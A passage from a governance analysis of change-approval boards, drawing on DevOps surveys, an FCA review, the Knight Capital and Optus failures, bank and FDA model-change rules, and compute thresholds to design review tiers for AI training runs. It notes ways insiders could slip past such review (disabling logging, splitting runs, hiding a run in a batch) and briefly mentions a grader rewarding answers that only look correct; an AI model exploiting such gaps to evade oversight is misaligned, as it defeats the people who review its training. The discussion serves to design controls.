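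*Chapter 7*, a set of online study notes on the book, summarises its comparison of four approval arrangements. Organisations that sent every change to an outside body performed worse than those with peer review or no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This last result is the most relevant to change classes, which exist to keep most changes away from the board. *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, found no correlation between sending all changes to the board and better availability or lower failure rates.

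The 2019 survey is less reassuring about selective boards because its question was about "significant" changes. But organisations that sent every change to a board could presumably also have answered yes, so the 2.6 figure doesn't isolate boards that review only the riskiest changes.

### Why the surveys can't settle the question

All of these findings are correlations between things respondents reported about their own workplaces. A company may set up a board because its releases keep failing. DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, and warns against it. If many boards begin this way, boards would be more common at poor performers even if they did no harm.

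An organisation's size could produce the same pattern. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and suggested heavy process and tightly connected systems as likely reasons. Tightly connected systems are harder to change safely, and they also give a company a good reason to want a board.

The performance measures also favour speed. In 2014 Puppet Labs built its overall score from release frequency, delivery time and recovery time. It left out the failure rate, which didn't correlate significantly with the other three. Boards make people wait, so they almost automatically lower a score like this.

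The lack of a link between boards and failure rates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Puppet Labs found that the failure rate in 2014 had no strong correlation with any specific practice, including version control (keeping a full history of every file) and automated testing, which few engineers would call useless. People's estimates of their own failure rates are probably too rough to reveal moderate effects. If so, the survey could also have missed a moderate benefit from boards.

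Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) surveyed more than 2,400 people and found that firms with highly "orthodox" approval were nine times as likely to have a very inefficient change process as firms with little of it (83% against 9%). Orthodox approval meant committees, sign-off from several levels of management, fixed windows for changes, and a rule that requesters could not carry out their own changes. However, firms received a higher efficiency score if they needed only one approval and if their waiting periods were shorter than two weeks. Requiring several levels of sign-off therefore lowers a firm's score by definition, which makes part of the ninefold difference circular.

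Puppet and CircleCI also gave firms a separate score for successful changes that combined failure rate with release frequency. Firms with plenty of automation and little orthodox approval did best, but firms with little of either also did well. Both groups consisted mainly of smaller companies. Among firms with the most advanced DevOps practices, those that combined automation with heavy approval were not far behind on recovery, with 68% able to restore service within a day compared with 77% of the group with light approval. They were ahead on security, with 75% able to close critical holes within a day compared with 60% of the light-approval group.

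Staff at firms with heavy approval and heavy automation had the most faith in their change process, although 93% of them reported low or very low efficiency. Their confidence may have been misplaced, as Puppet and CircleCI suspect. They may also have cared more about avoiding outages than about releasing often, and avoiding outages counts for little in the scores.

The surveys make a good case against sending every change to a board, because this certainly causes delay and nobody has found a benefit. They are much weaker evidence about a board that reviews a few dangerous changes a month. Fowler, in *My Foreword to Accelerate*, also points out that the book covers only the process of getting finished code into a live system. It doesn't address whether a company should have started the work.

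### A regulator's review of a million changes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, had better data. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), it analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019, and it also used questionnaires and workshops. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes, according to *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

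Boards review the hardest changes, so the higher failure rate for major changes doesn't mean that boards failed. Nobody knows how many of those changes would have failed without a review.

The rate for emergency changes is more surprising, since they get the least scrutiny beforehand. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) mentions another possibility, that an incident is often already open when the change happens. If staff record a botched repair under the existing incident, it won't count as a new one, and the 1.5% rate would be too low.

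Major changes caused about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. Even a perfect board that reviewed every major change, and nothing else, would not have prevented the other 81%. The smaller changes that caused those incidents need tests, gradual release and quick rollback instead. However, major changes may well have caused more harm per incident, which the counts don't measure.

Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements. As evidence for formal process, this finding has the same flaw as the surveys. A firm may have new arrangements because it replaced the old ones after a bad year. "Governance" also covers much more than a board. The FCA found that frequent releases were also associated with success. *Implementing Technology Change* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) reports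 that workshop participants attributed this partly to smaller batches of changes.

### Does a high approval rate mean rubber-stamping?

The FCA found that change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. It therefore questioned whether such boards provide real assurance. Most firms had expressed confidence in their own oversight, but according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, those answers probably reflected some response bias. The DORA and Puppet surveys may have the same bias.

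An approval rate alone is very weak evidence of whether a board helps. Suppose 5% of major changes have a serious fault. A perfect board would reject exactly those and approve 95%. A board that rejected 5% of changes at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only one faulty change in twenty on average. Good screening before the meeting also raises the approval rate, as it did for the Apollo board. A board may also prevent failures by sending changes back with modifications, without recording a rejection.

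A board that rejects nothing for a year is harder to defend. The FCA's figures imply about 68,000 major changes at roughly 24 firms, or about 2,850 per firm. At the average incident rate, about 108 of those would have caused incidents. A board that reviewed all of a firm's major changes and rejected none would have approved all 108. Some of those faults were probably impossible to foresee, but it is unlikely that all were.

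Some boards may approve nearly everything because they have no time to do anything else. A firm with 2,850 major changes a year has about 55 a week, so a one-hour weekly meeting would allow about a minute for each. At ten minutes each, the average review time at the Royal Bank of Canada, they would take more than nine hours. These numbers are only a rough guide, because firms vary a great deal and large ones may have several boards.

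Puppet and CircleCI also found that, at firms with both heavy approval and heavy automation, staff commonly reported approvers approving changes without proper thought and teams bypassing the process without consequences.

Simmons & Simmons reports a more favourable interpretation from the FCA, that boards may act more like flight control than like inspectors. An air traffic controller rarely forbids a flight but does stop two aircraft from using the same runway at once. A board that only prevents clashes could be worth its members' time, as long as nobody treats its approval as a safety inspection. Workshop participants wanted something closer to inspection. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), they suggested that firms choose members carefully so that the board can check changes thoroughly.

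A company could measure what its board contributes. It could record every change that the board altered and ask an independent engineer whether the alteration mattered. It could also submit some requests with planted faults, count how many the board caught, and withdraw the requests before anyone acted on them. For changes that are risky but not dangerous, it could send a random half to the board and the other half to a peer reviewer. It would need about 1,200 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 3.8% to 1.9%. An average firm in the FCA's sample could reach that number within a year, but a company with only a few dozen major changes a year would have to rely on planted faults instead.

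### Failures are not the same as sabotage

DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades service and needs a fix, and the FCA counted incidents. If a programmer competently adds a hidden account to a payroll system, service continues as normal and nobody reports an incident, so the change would count as a success in both sets of statistics. The finding that boards don't lower failure rates is therefore not evidence about whether they deter or catch deliberate abuse.

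DORA accepts separation of duties. It recommends that another team member review the code and that the development software record who wrote and who approved each change. This makes abuse harder for someone acting alone, but a close colleague is a weak guard against it. A reviewer from another department could add protection that failure rates would not measure.

### Knight Capital and Optus

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a change that no second person had checked, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

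Knight was adding code to the system that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician missed the last of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced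 4 million trades.

A board meeting might not have prevented this. The plan to install the code on all eight servers was sound, but a technician made a mistake while carrying it out. A colleague with a checklist or a program that compared the eight servers would probably have caught it. A good board might still have asked why Knight was reusing an old flag before removing the old code.

Installing in stages didn't help Knight either, because the new trading programme only began on 1 August, and until then the missing code on the eighth server had caused no visible problem. A staged release gives a warning only if people use each stage and somebody watches the results. From about 8 a.m. that day, Knight's systems did send staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight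 also had no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders as its losses grew.

In September 2025, a firewall upgrade that bypassed senior review at the Australian telephone company Optus cut off many calls to the emergency number for almost 14 hours. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that 605 callers sought help, about 75% of the calls could not connect, and two of them ended in deaths. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that the upgrade bypassed review because somebody had wrongly classed it as low-risk and urgent.

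The change request also contained incorrect instructions. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reports that staff had doubts about the request but did not escalate them. An engineer chose to isolate the equipment for safety, but nobody diverted the traffic first. Senior reviewers might have asked where emergency calls would go in the meantime, but they never saw the change because of how it was classified.

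Both cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often a second reviewer or a board prevents harm. They do show two ways a process can fail. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and at Optus the people who should have checked the plan never saw it.

### The work DORA would leave to boards

Recent research hasn't replaced the older surveys. DORA's current guidance still relies on the 2019 results, and the 2026 studies at ING and the Royal Bank of Canada tested risk scores but did not compare changes that a board had reviewed with changes it had not. Organisations still rely on boards, as HGTC's procedure of January 2026 shows.

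DORA would keep change advisory boards but move the approval of individual changes to colleagues on the same team, backed by automated tests. It would also make the ordinary approval route fast enough to use in an emergency. It warns against treating all changes alike and recommends continuous analysis to pick out high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. It doesn't specify who should provide that scrutiny, so a small expert panel could do it.

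Clear rules help even where a board remains. In the 2019 survey, respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. This is another correlation, but explaining the existing process takes little effort and carries little risk.

Under DORA's plan, the board would keep teams informed of each other's work, help them improve how they release software, and advise on decisions that need approval from senior management, such as whether to launch sooner or take less risk. A colleague who reviews the code can judge whether it works, but usually has no authority to decide how much risk the company should accept for an earlier launch.

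## What carries over from IT changes to training runs

An AI developer that wants to use change classes must first decide what counts as a change. Training runs are the obvious candidates, but staff can also alter how a model behaves, or whom it can affect, without a training run.

### The changes an AI developer would have to class

The table lists the main cases. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a model receives before every conversation. A *safety filter* is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers.

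| Change | What it alters | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a pre-training run | Creates a new set of weights | The model has dangerous abilities that nobody planned |
| Altering data or objectives mid-run | The product of a run that already has approval | An engineer adds slanted text in the final week |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, through the tasks and the grading procedure | The grader rewards answers that only look correct |
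| Fine-tuning | The weights, usually with little computation | An insider trains the model to favour one person |
| Changing a system prompt or safety filter | The live model's behaviour, but not its weights | A looser filter lets through requests for help with weapons |
| Changing monitoring or access rights | Who can reach the weights, and what colleagues can see | Somebody turns off logging before an unapproved run |
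| Widening who may use a model | Possibly nothing in the software | A fault that 50 testers never met reaches millions of people |

Changes made during a training run are easy to overlook because the run already has approval. A run that lasts for months rarely follows its original plan exactly, and after enough adjustments the change request no longer matches the run. The request could list what engineers may do without further approval, such as restarting after a hardware fault. New data or a new grading procedure would then need a new request.

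The risk rating for turning off monitoring should depend on what the monitoring protects, because somebody planning abuse would probably start by turning it off. Turning it off does no harm in itself, so it may be rated low-risk on a form that counts the users a change affects. Widening access is hard to catch because it may need no engineering. For example, an administrator could add a department to a permissions list, and a model that 50 researchers had used would then advise 5,000 people.

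### How a training run differs from an IT change

| Feature | Typical IT change | Largest pre-training runs | Small fine-tune or prompt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo it? | Usually | They can delete the weights, but the time and money are gone | Usually |
| Do they know its effect beforehand? | Mostly | Roughly | Partly |
| How often does it happen? | Up to hundreds a day at a large bank | Rarely, because each run ties up so much hardware | Often |
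| How long does it take? | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months | Minutes to days |
| What does a delay cost? | Little for one change, a lot if every change waits | Millions of dollars a day if chips stand idle, little if review happens during planning | Little for one change, a lot if every change waits |
| Is failure visible? | Often | Often not | Often not |

A finished training run is easier to undo than a deployment. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can return to an earlier copy or delete the model, and a model that nobody uses has changed no live system. The main exception is theft, because a rollback plan can't delete a stolen copy. Reinforcement learning can be another, since the model may use real tools or websites while it trains. A company can withdraw a deployed model, but that doesn't remove the code it has written or undo decisions people made on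 its advice.

Developers know what will go into a large run well before it starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists facts a company could disclose in advance to governments or the public, including the run's dates, expected FLOP, data, expected capability level and security, and who will test the model and for how long. An internal reviewer would need the same facts.

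A reviewer can also use some of these facts to check the others. *Scaling laws* are statistical patterns that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it, so the figures in a request should be roughly consistent. If a request combines an enormous run with a modest forecast of ability, the reviewer should ask why. But Belfield also warns that scaling laws are inexact and that training can bring surprises, so a reviewer can judge a run's inputs fairly well but can only estimate its result.

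The cost of delay depends on when the review takes place. A run on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $4.8 million a day, so waiting 5.5 days for a weekly board, the average calculated earlier, would cost about $26 million if the chips stood idle. But companies plan such runs long in advance, and a review held while engineers are still preparing the data doesn't delay the run. Belfield expects the paperwork to cost a small fraction of the run. An unplanned halt partway through costs much more than a review beforehand, unless other jobs can use the chips.

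Some training failures are obvious, such as a model that stops improving, but the failures that matter most for safety may not show in ordinary use. If an insider trains a model to favour one politician, whether through a large run or a small fine-tune, the model may still write excellent code.

### Why a run and its product need separate approvals

Reviewers can learn much of what they need to know about a model only after training. If approval for a run also covered use of the resulting model, they would be approving the use of a model that did not exist yet. But if the first review came after training, the weights would already exist, and somebody could steal them or use them secretly.

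The developer should therefore approve a model twice, as the bank did with its database upgrade. The first approval is for training the model and covers its data, its security and the tests that will follow. The second is for using the model and covers who may use it, for what purposes and with what safeguards.

The second approval has to come before internal deployment, which may be long before any public release. Stix and colleagues note that a company's in-house version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one. Testers need earlier access, so the approval for the training run should also cover testing in an isolated environment.

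A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will find it very hard to refuse to use it. Writing the conditions for use into the request for the training run would help. Managers could still drop a condition later, but they would have to do so openly.

For a small fine-tune, one reviewer and a set of automatic tests could handle both the approval for the training run and the approval for use in minutes, without two separate meetings. A prompt edit involves no training run, so it needs only the approval for use.

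### Which findings about IT boards transfer

The evidence against sending every change to a board applies to most of an AI developer's daily work. Small fine-tunes, prompt edits and filter updates are frequent and usually easy to reverse. DORA argues that slow approval turns many small changes into a few large ones, and that could happen in AI development too.

The argument that review boards make changes rarer and larger is much weaker for the largest training runs, which are rare and large with or without a board. Still, if approvals are hard to get, research teams may pack every untested idea into the next approved run. The scarcity of chips probably pushes them to do this already.

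None of this shows that boards work for large runs. A developer doing five large runs a year would need about 480 years to test this alone, because the randomised comparison described earlier needs about 1,200 changes in each half. Risk scores based on past incidents would also have too little data, because no developer is likely to have nearly as many disastrous runs as the Royal Bank of Canada had harmful changes. A clean record with weaker models also provides little evidence about a stronger one.

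The findings about people should transfer better. Engineers with deadlines will still have reasons to understate risk or split a job to stay below a threshold, and overloaded reviewers will still approve things they haven't read properly.

### How EU supervisors class changes to banks' risk models

Bank supervisors have long had to sort changes to models into classes. An EU bank can, with permission, use its own statistical models to estimate losses on its loans. The estimates determine each loan's risk weight, which affects how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank saves money if its model makes loans look safer, just as an AI company may save time if its tests make a new model look harmless.

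The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) divides changes to these models into three classes:

- **Approval beforehand.** A change is "material" if it appears on a list of important changes, lowers the whole group's risk-weighted credit exposures by 1.5%, or lowers the exposures covered by that model by 15% or more.
- **Notice at least two months beforehand.** This applies to changes on a second list and to any change that lowers the model's own exposures by at least 5%.
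- **Notice afterwards.** The bank reports everything else at least once a year.

A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which its mortgage model covers €20 billion. A new version of the model would reduce the €20 billion to €18.4 billion, lowering the group's total by 1.6%, so the bank needs approval. If it made the change in two steps of €0.8 billion, each would lower the group's total by about 0.8% and the mortgage figure by about 4%. The bank could report both steps afterwards unless one of the lists applied. The regulation therefore forbids splitting a material change, and it requires banks to choose the highest possible class when in doubt.

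These thresholds count only decreases, so a new version that makes existing loans look riskier will never cross them. This makes sense because the main temptation is to understate risk. An AI developer could likewise require more review for loosening a safeguard than for tightening one.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts such rules, proposed a revision in March 2026. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* keeps the three classes and these percentages but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. Supervisors had received so many approval requests that banks faced "undue delays". Thiele's *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, a consultancy article, puts the typical wait at 12 to 18 months or more.

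The EBA considered relying on the percentages alone, but about 70% of recent material changes would then not have needed approval, which it thought unwarranted. It noted that the effects of a fundamental change may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. The draft would therefore require approval for a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, even if the bank's figures stayed the same. Lower thresholds would not have solved the problem, because they would have caught mostly harmless changes. An AI developer that classed runs by FLOP alone could similarly miss fundamental changes to a model, since a small run can also make them.

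The draft has a useful rule for changes to validation tests. A bank must give two months' notice before removing a test or lowering its pass mark, but it can report stricter tests afterwards. Changes to the validation team's position in the organisation also need advance notice, because they could weaken its ability to challenge others. For tests, advance notice is required only if the new approach is "unequivocally" more lenient, so a bank might avoid it by substituting a test that is only arguably easier. An AI developer worried about insiders should review every substitution beforehand.

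Under the draft, a bank also needs approval to use an existing model on new kinds of loans, unless it can prove that the model's data represent those loans. Even with that proof, it needs approval if the new loans would add 15% or more to the model's risk-weighted exposures. An AI developer could similarly ask for evidence that tests with one audience reliably predict results with the next.

Banks would set some cut-offs themselves, including how much a new version may change the ranking of borrowers before the change counts as fundamental. This leaves some room for self-serving choices, even with a supervisor watching. An AI company that wrote its own scheme would have more room for such choices, because it would set every cut-off.

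The Commission must endorse the draft before it can take effect, and the 2014 regulation was still in force in July 2026. Separate EU rules for market risk models, adopted in July 2025, also distinguish approval from notification, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has decided to do much of its own checking after a bank changes a model. The ECB (2026) announced in March that from 1 October 2026 a bank can use a materially changed model soon after submitting a complete application, provided the bank's internal control staff have credibly confirmed that the model meets the rules. Until the ECB has investigated the model on site, risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their current level, so a model that would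 cut them by 10% can cut them by only 2% at first. In sensitive cases the ECB can still make a bank wait for the investigation before using the model.

One reason for the reform was that banks' requests were taking up the inspectors' time. Requests for approval triggered more than 90% of the 74 on-site investigations of models that the ECB conducted in 2025. A review body at an AI company could have the same problem if it looked only at what people submitted.

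The 98% floor works because it limits the main danger, a capital shortfall, to a small, known amount. An AI developer could imitate it by giving a new model to a few users under tight restrictions while testing continues. But no single number measures the harm a misused model could do, so the developer would know much less about how much risk it was accepting.

### How the FDA approves model updates in advance

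The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some model updates before manufacturers make them. For example, software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans may improve with new data, but a significant update can require a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the updates it describes without applying again for each one. Congress provided a legal basis for these plans in December 2022, according to the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024).

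The current guidance for AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that a plan covers only modifications that would otherwise need a new submission. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review. The maker of the stroke software might propose to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. Its plan could require each new version to miss no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of cases. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan.

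The FDA's advance approval of a manufacturer's updates is similar to a standard change, but it doesn't have to be based on past successes. The FDA may approve an update that nobody has tried yet, so it has to rely on the methods and tests that the manufacturer promises to use.

An AI developer could use such a plan for a customer-service model that it fine-tunes every month on new product manuals. The plan would specify the data source, the maximum amount of training and the tests, and any update that failed a test would go to individual review. A plan would not work for a new general-purpose model, because nobody could list in advance everything that might change. Such a plan also offers limited protection against an insider who controls the training data.

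Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. About 72% of the plans reported all the recommended elements, which in this study included a way of notifying users. The researchers could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans.

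Regulators are still extending the use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general as a priority. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting the plans in August 2026. Low use among device makers may be weak evidence about AI developers, because a company that updates the same model every week has more to gain from a plan than one that updates a device every few years.

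## Setting training-run tiers by compute

Compute, measured in FLOP, is the easiest basis for sorting training runs into tiers. A developer has to reserve chips before a run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use, even if it can't be sure of the result.

Compute is also hard to dispute, because the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to each job, records how many chips a job has and for how long. An engineer can more easily argue that a run is harmless than understate how many chips it uses. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission notes that compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, but calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

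California's legislators wanted similar qualities in a threshold. Under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, officials recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company could judge its internal tiers by the same criteria.

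### Calculating a run's compute

The Commission's guidelines give this formula:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it:

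10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The scheduler supplies the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed, but utilisation is the engineer's estimate. If the engineer wrote 25% instead of 40%, the same booking would come to only 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can prevent this discrepancy by using one standard utilisation figure for every request and correcting the total after the run.

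Reviewers can also check the booking against the plan. Training the earlier example model, with 100 billion weights, needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule of thumb. If its team booked 10,000 chips for 30 days, the team would have about 70% more compute than the plan requires. A reviewer should ask about the extra time, which may be an allowance for crashes and restarts but could also be used to train something that isn't in the request.

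The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A run estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore use as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. A developer that wants to be sure of catching every run above 10²⁵ should set its internal threshold at about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

### Adding up runs along the lineage

Suppose the team separately requests two 15-day runs, and the second continues from the first run's weights. Each run uses about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below a 10²⁵ line, but the final model has had as much training as before, about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer therefore has to add up compute along the *model lineage*, the chain of runs from which a model descends.

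The Commission's rules for counting compute are a reasonable starting point. A company should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote). If a model writes 100 samples and the team keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The company can leave out safety tests and experiments that only taught its staff something.

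Teams sometimes merge the weights of two models, and the Commission counts the training of both. If the two share an ancestor, it makes sense to count that ancestor once. For example, merging two fine-tunes of 4 × 10²³ FLOP each, both descended from a base model of 9 × 10²⁴, gives a total of 9.8 × 10²⁴. Counting the base twice would give 1.88 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the merged model over the threshold.

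If tiers depend on lineage totals, every model descended from a base model above the threshold is also above it, so a fine-tune of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would go to the same approvers as the original run. The record therefore also needs to show the compute added since the last full review. A small fine-tune can then stay in a low tier unless something else about it is risky, while a long series of them will eventually trigger a new review.

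### The legal thresholds

The EU, California and New York all use compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Line | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| Commission guidelines on modifying another company's model | More than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties |
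| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents |

The EU presumes that a model above its 10²⁵ compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept both the threshold and the notification deadline, which is two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run, so the two weeks can start before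 training does. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer worried about what its own staff do with an unreleased model therefore can't rely on the Act.

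The one-third rule applies when one company modifies another's model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the second company becomes a provider once its own training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

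The guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 text. The date may be a misprint, but a company close to the one-third threshold should check that it has the current version.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The 10,000 chips in the example would take about 289 days to reach it. The compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from internal use, which makes California's law more relevant to unreleased models than the EU's.

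The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, along with some models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one (Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*). An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended definition of covered models has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment also replaced a compute test for "large" developers with a revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

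These laws set duties for companies but do not appoint anyone inside a company to approve a run. California's and New York's come closest, because they require large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company still chooses who makes that decision, and it could choose the head of the project, who has the most to gain from approval.

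### How many jobs each cut-off would catch

A cut-off is useful only if reviewers can handle the jobs above it. The best way to choose one is to calculate the FLOP of every job in last year's scheduler log and count how many exceed each possible cut-off.

Even without a log, a developer can work out an upper limit on its number of runs from how many operations its cluster can perform in a year. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 of the chips in the example could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough for 126 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP if the cluster did nothing else.

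| Cut-off (FLOP) | Chip-hours to reach it | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Most jobs per year that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000 | 126,000 |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 | 12,600 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 1,260 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | 126 |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | 12 |

The true counts should be well below these limits, because many runs will exceed the cut-off by a wide margin and the cluster will also run smaller jobs. But the limits still rule out some choices. With a cut-off at 10²⁵, a weekly board would see at most two or three new runs per meeting. With a cut-off at 10²³, it could see more than 240, which it would not have time to read.

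A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would still leave a lot of research unaffected. A single server with eight chips would need about a year to reach it, so any experiment that fits on one server and finishes within a few months would stay below it.

Experiments need their own compute totals. The Commission excludes failed experiments from a released model's compute count, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure that model. But a failed experiment also produces weights that somebody could steal or misuse. A scheme that counted only the final runs of released models would miss both the experiment and those weights.

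Researchers often run many versions of an experiment side by side. If a team trains 200 models at 10²³ FLOP each, the batch uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A correct lineage total counts each model separately, because the compute used on one doesn't make the others more capable. The developer could approve the batch once, with compute limits for each job and for the whole batch. The limit on each job matters more for security, because without it somebody could hide one large run in the batch.

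### What a FLOP count misses

A high FLOP count doesn't always mean a dangerous model. The Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times its usual threshold for a general-purpose model, but which can do only one kind of task. Treating such a model as dangerous wastes reviewers' time. Missing a dangerous model because its count is low is more serious, and can happen in several ways.

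As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁵, yet the run would fall well below a threshold set at 10²⁵. Some company policies try to correct for this by counting "effective compute", which scales up the raw figure to account for better methods.

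Lowering the line each year would also help, but it would put more jobs above the line. On the 100,000-chip cluster, moving the line from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁴ would raise the upper limit from 126 jobs a year to about 1,000. After a few more years of lowering, too many ordinary runs would be above the line for it to be useful on its own.

The legal compute thresholds may well rise. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. California officials must recommend updates that keep the law focused on frontier models. That makes sense for a law meant to spare smaller companies, but a model that can help somebody build a weapon doesn't become safer because newer models are better at it. A developer that copied the legal thresholds could end up relaxing its own reviews as its models became more dangerous.

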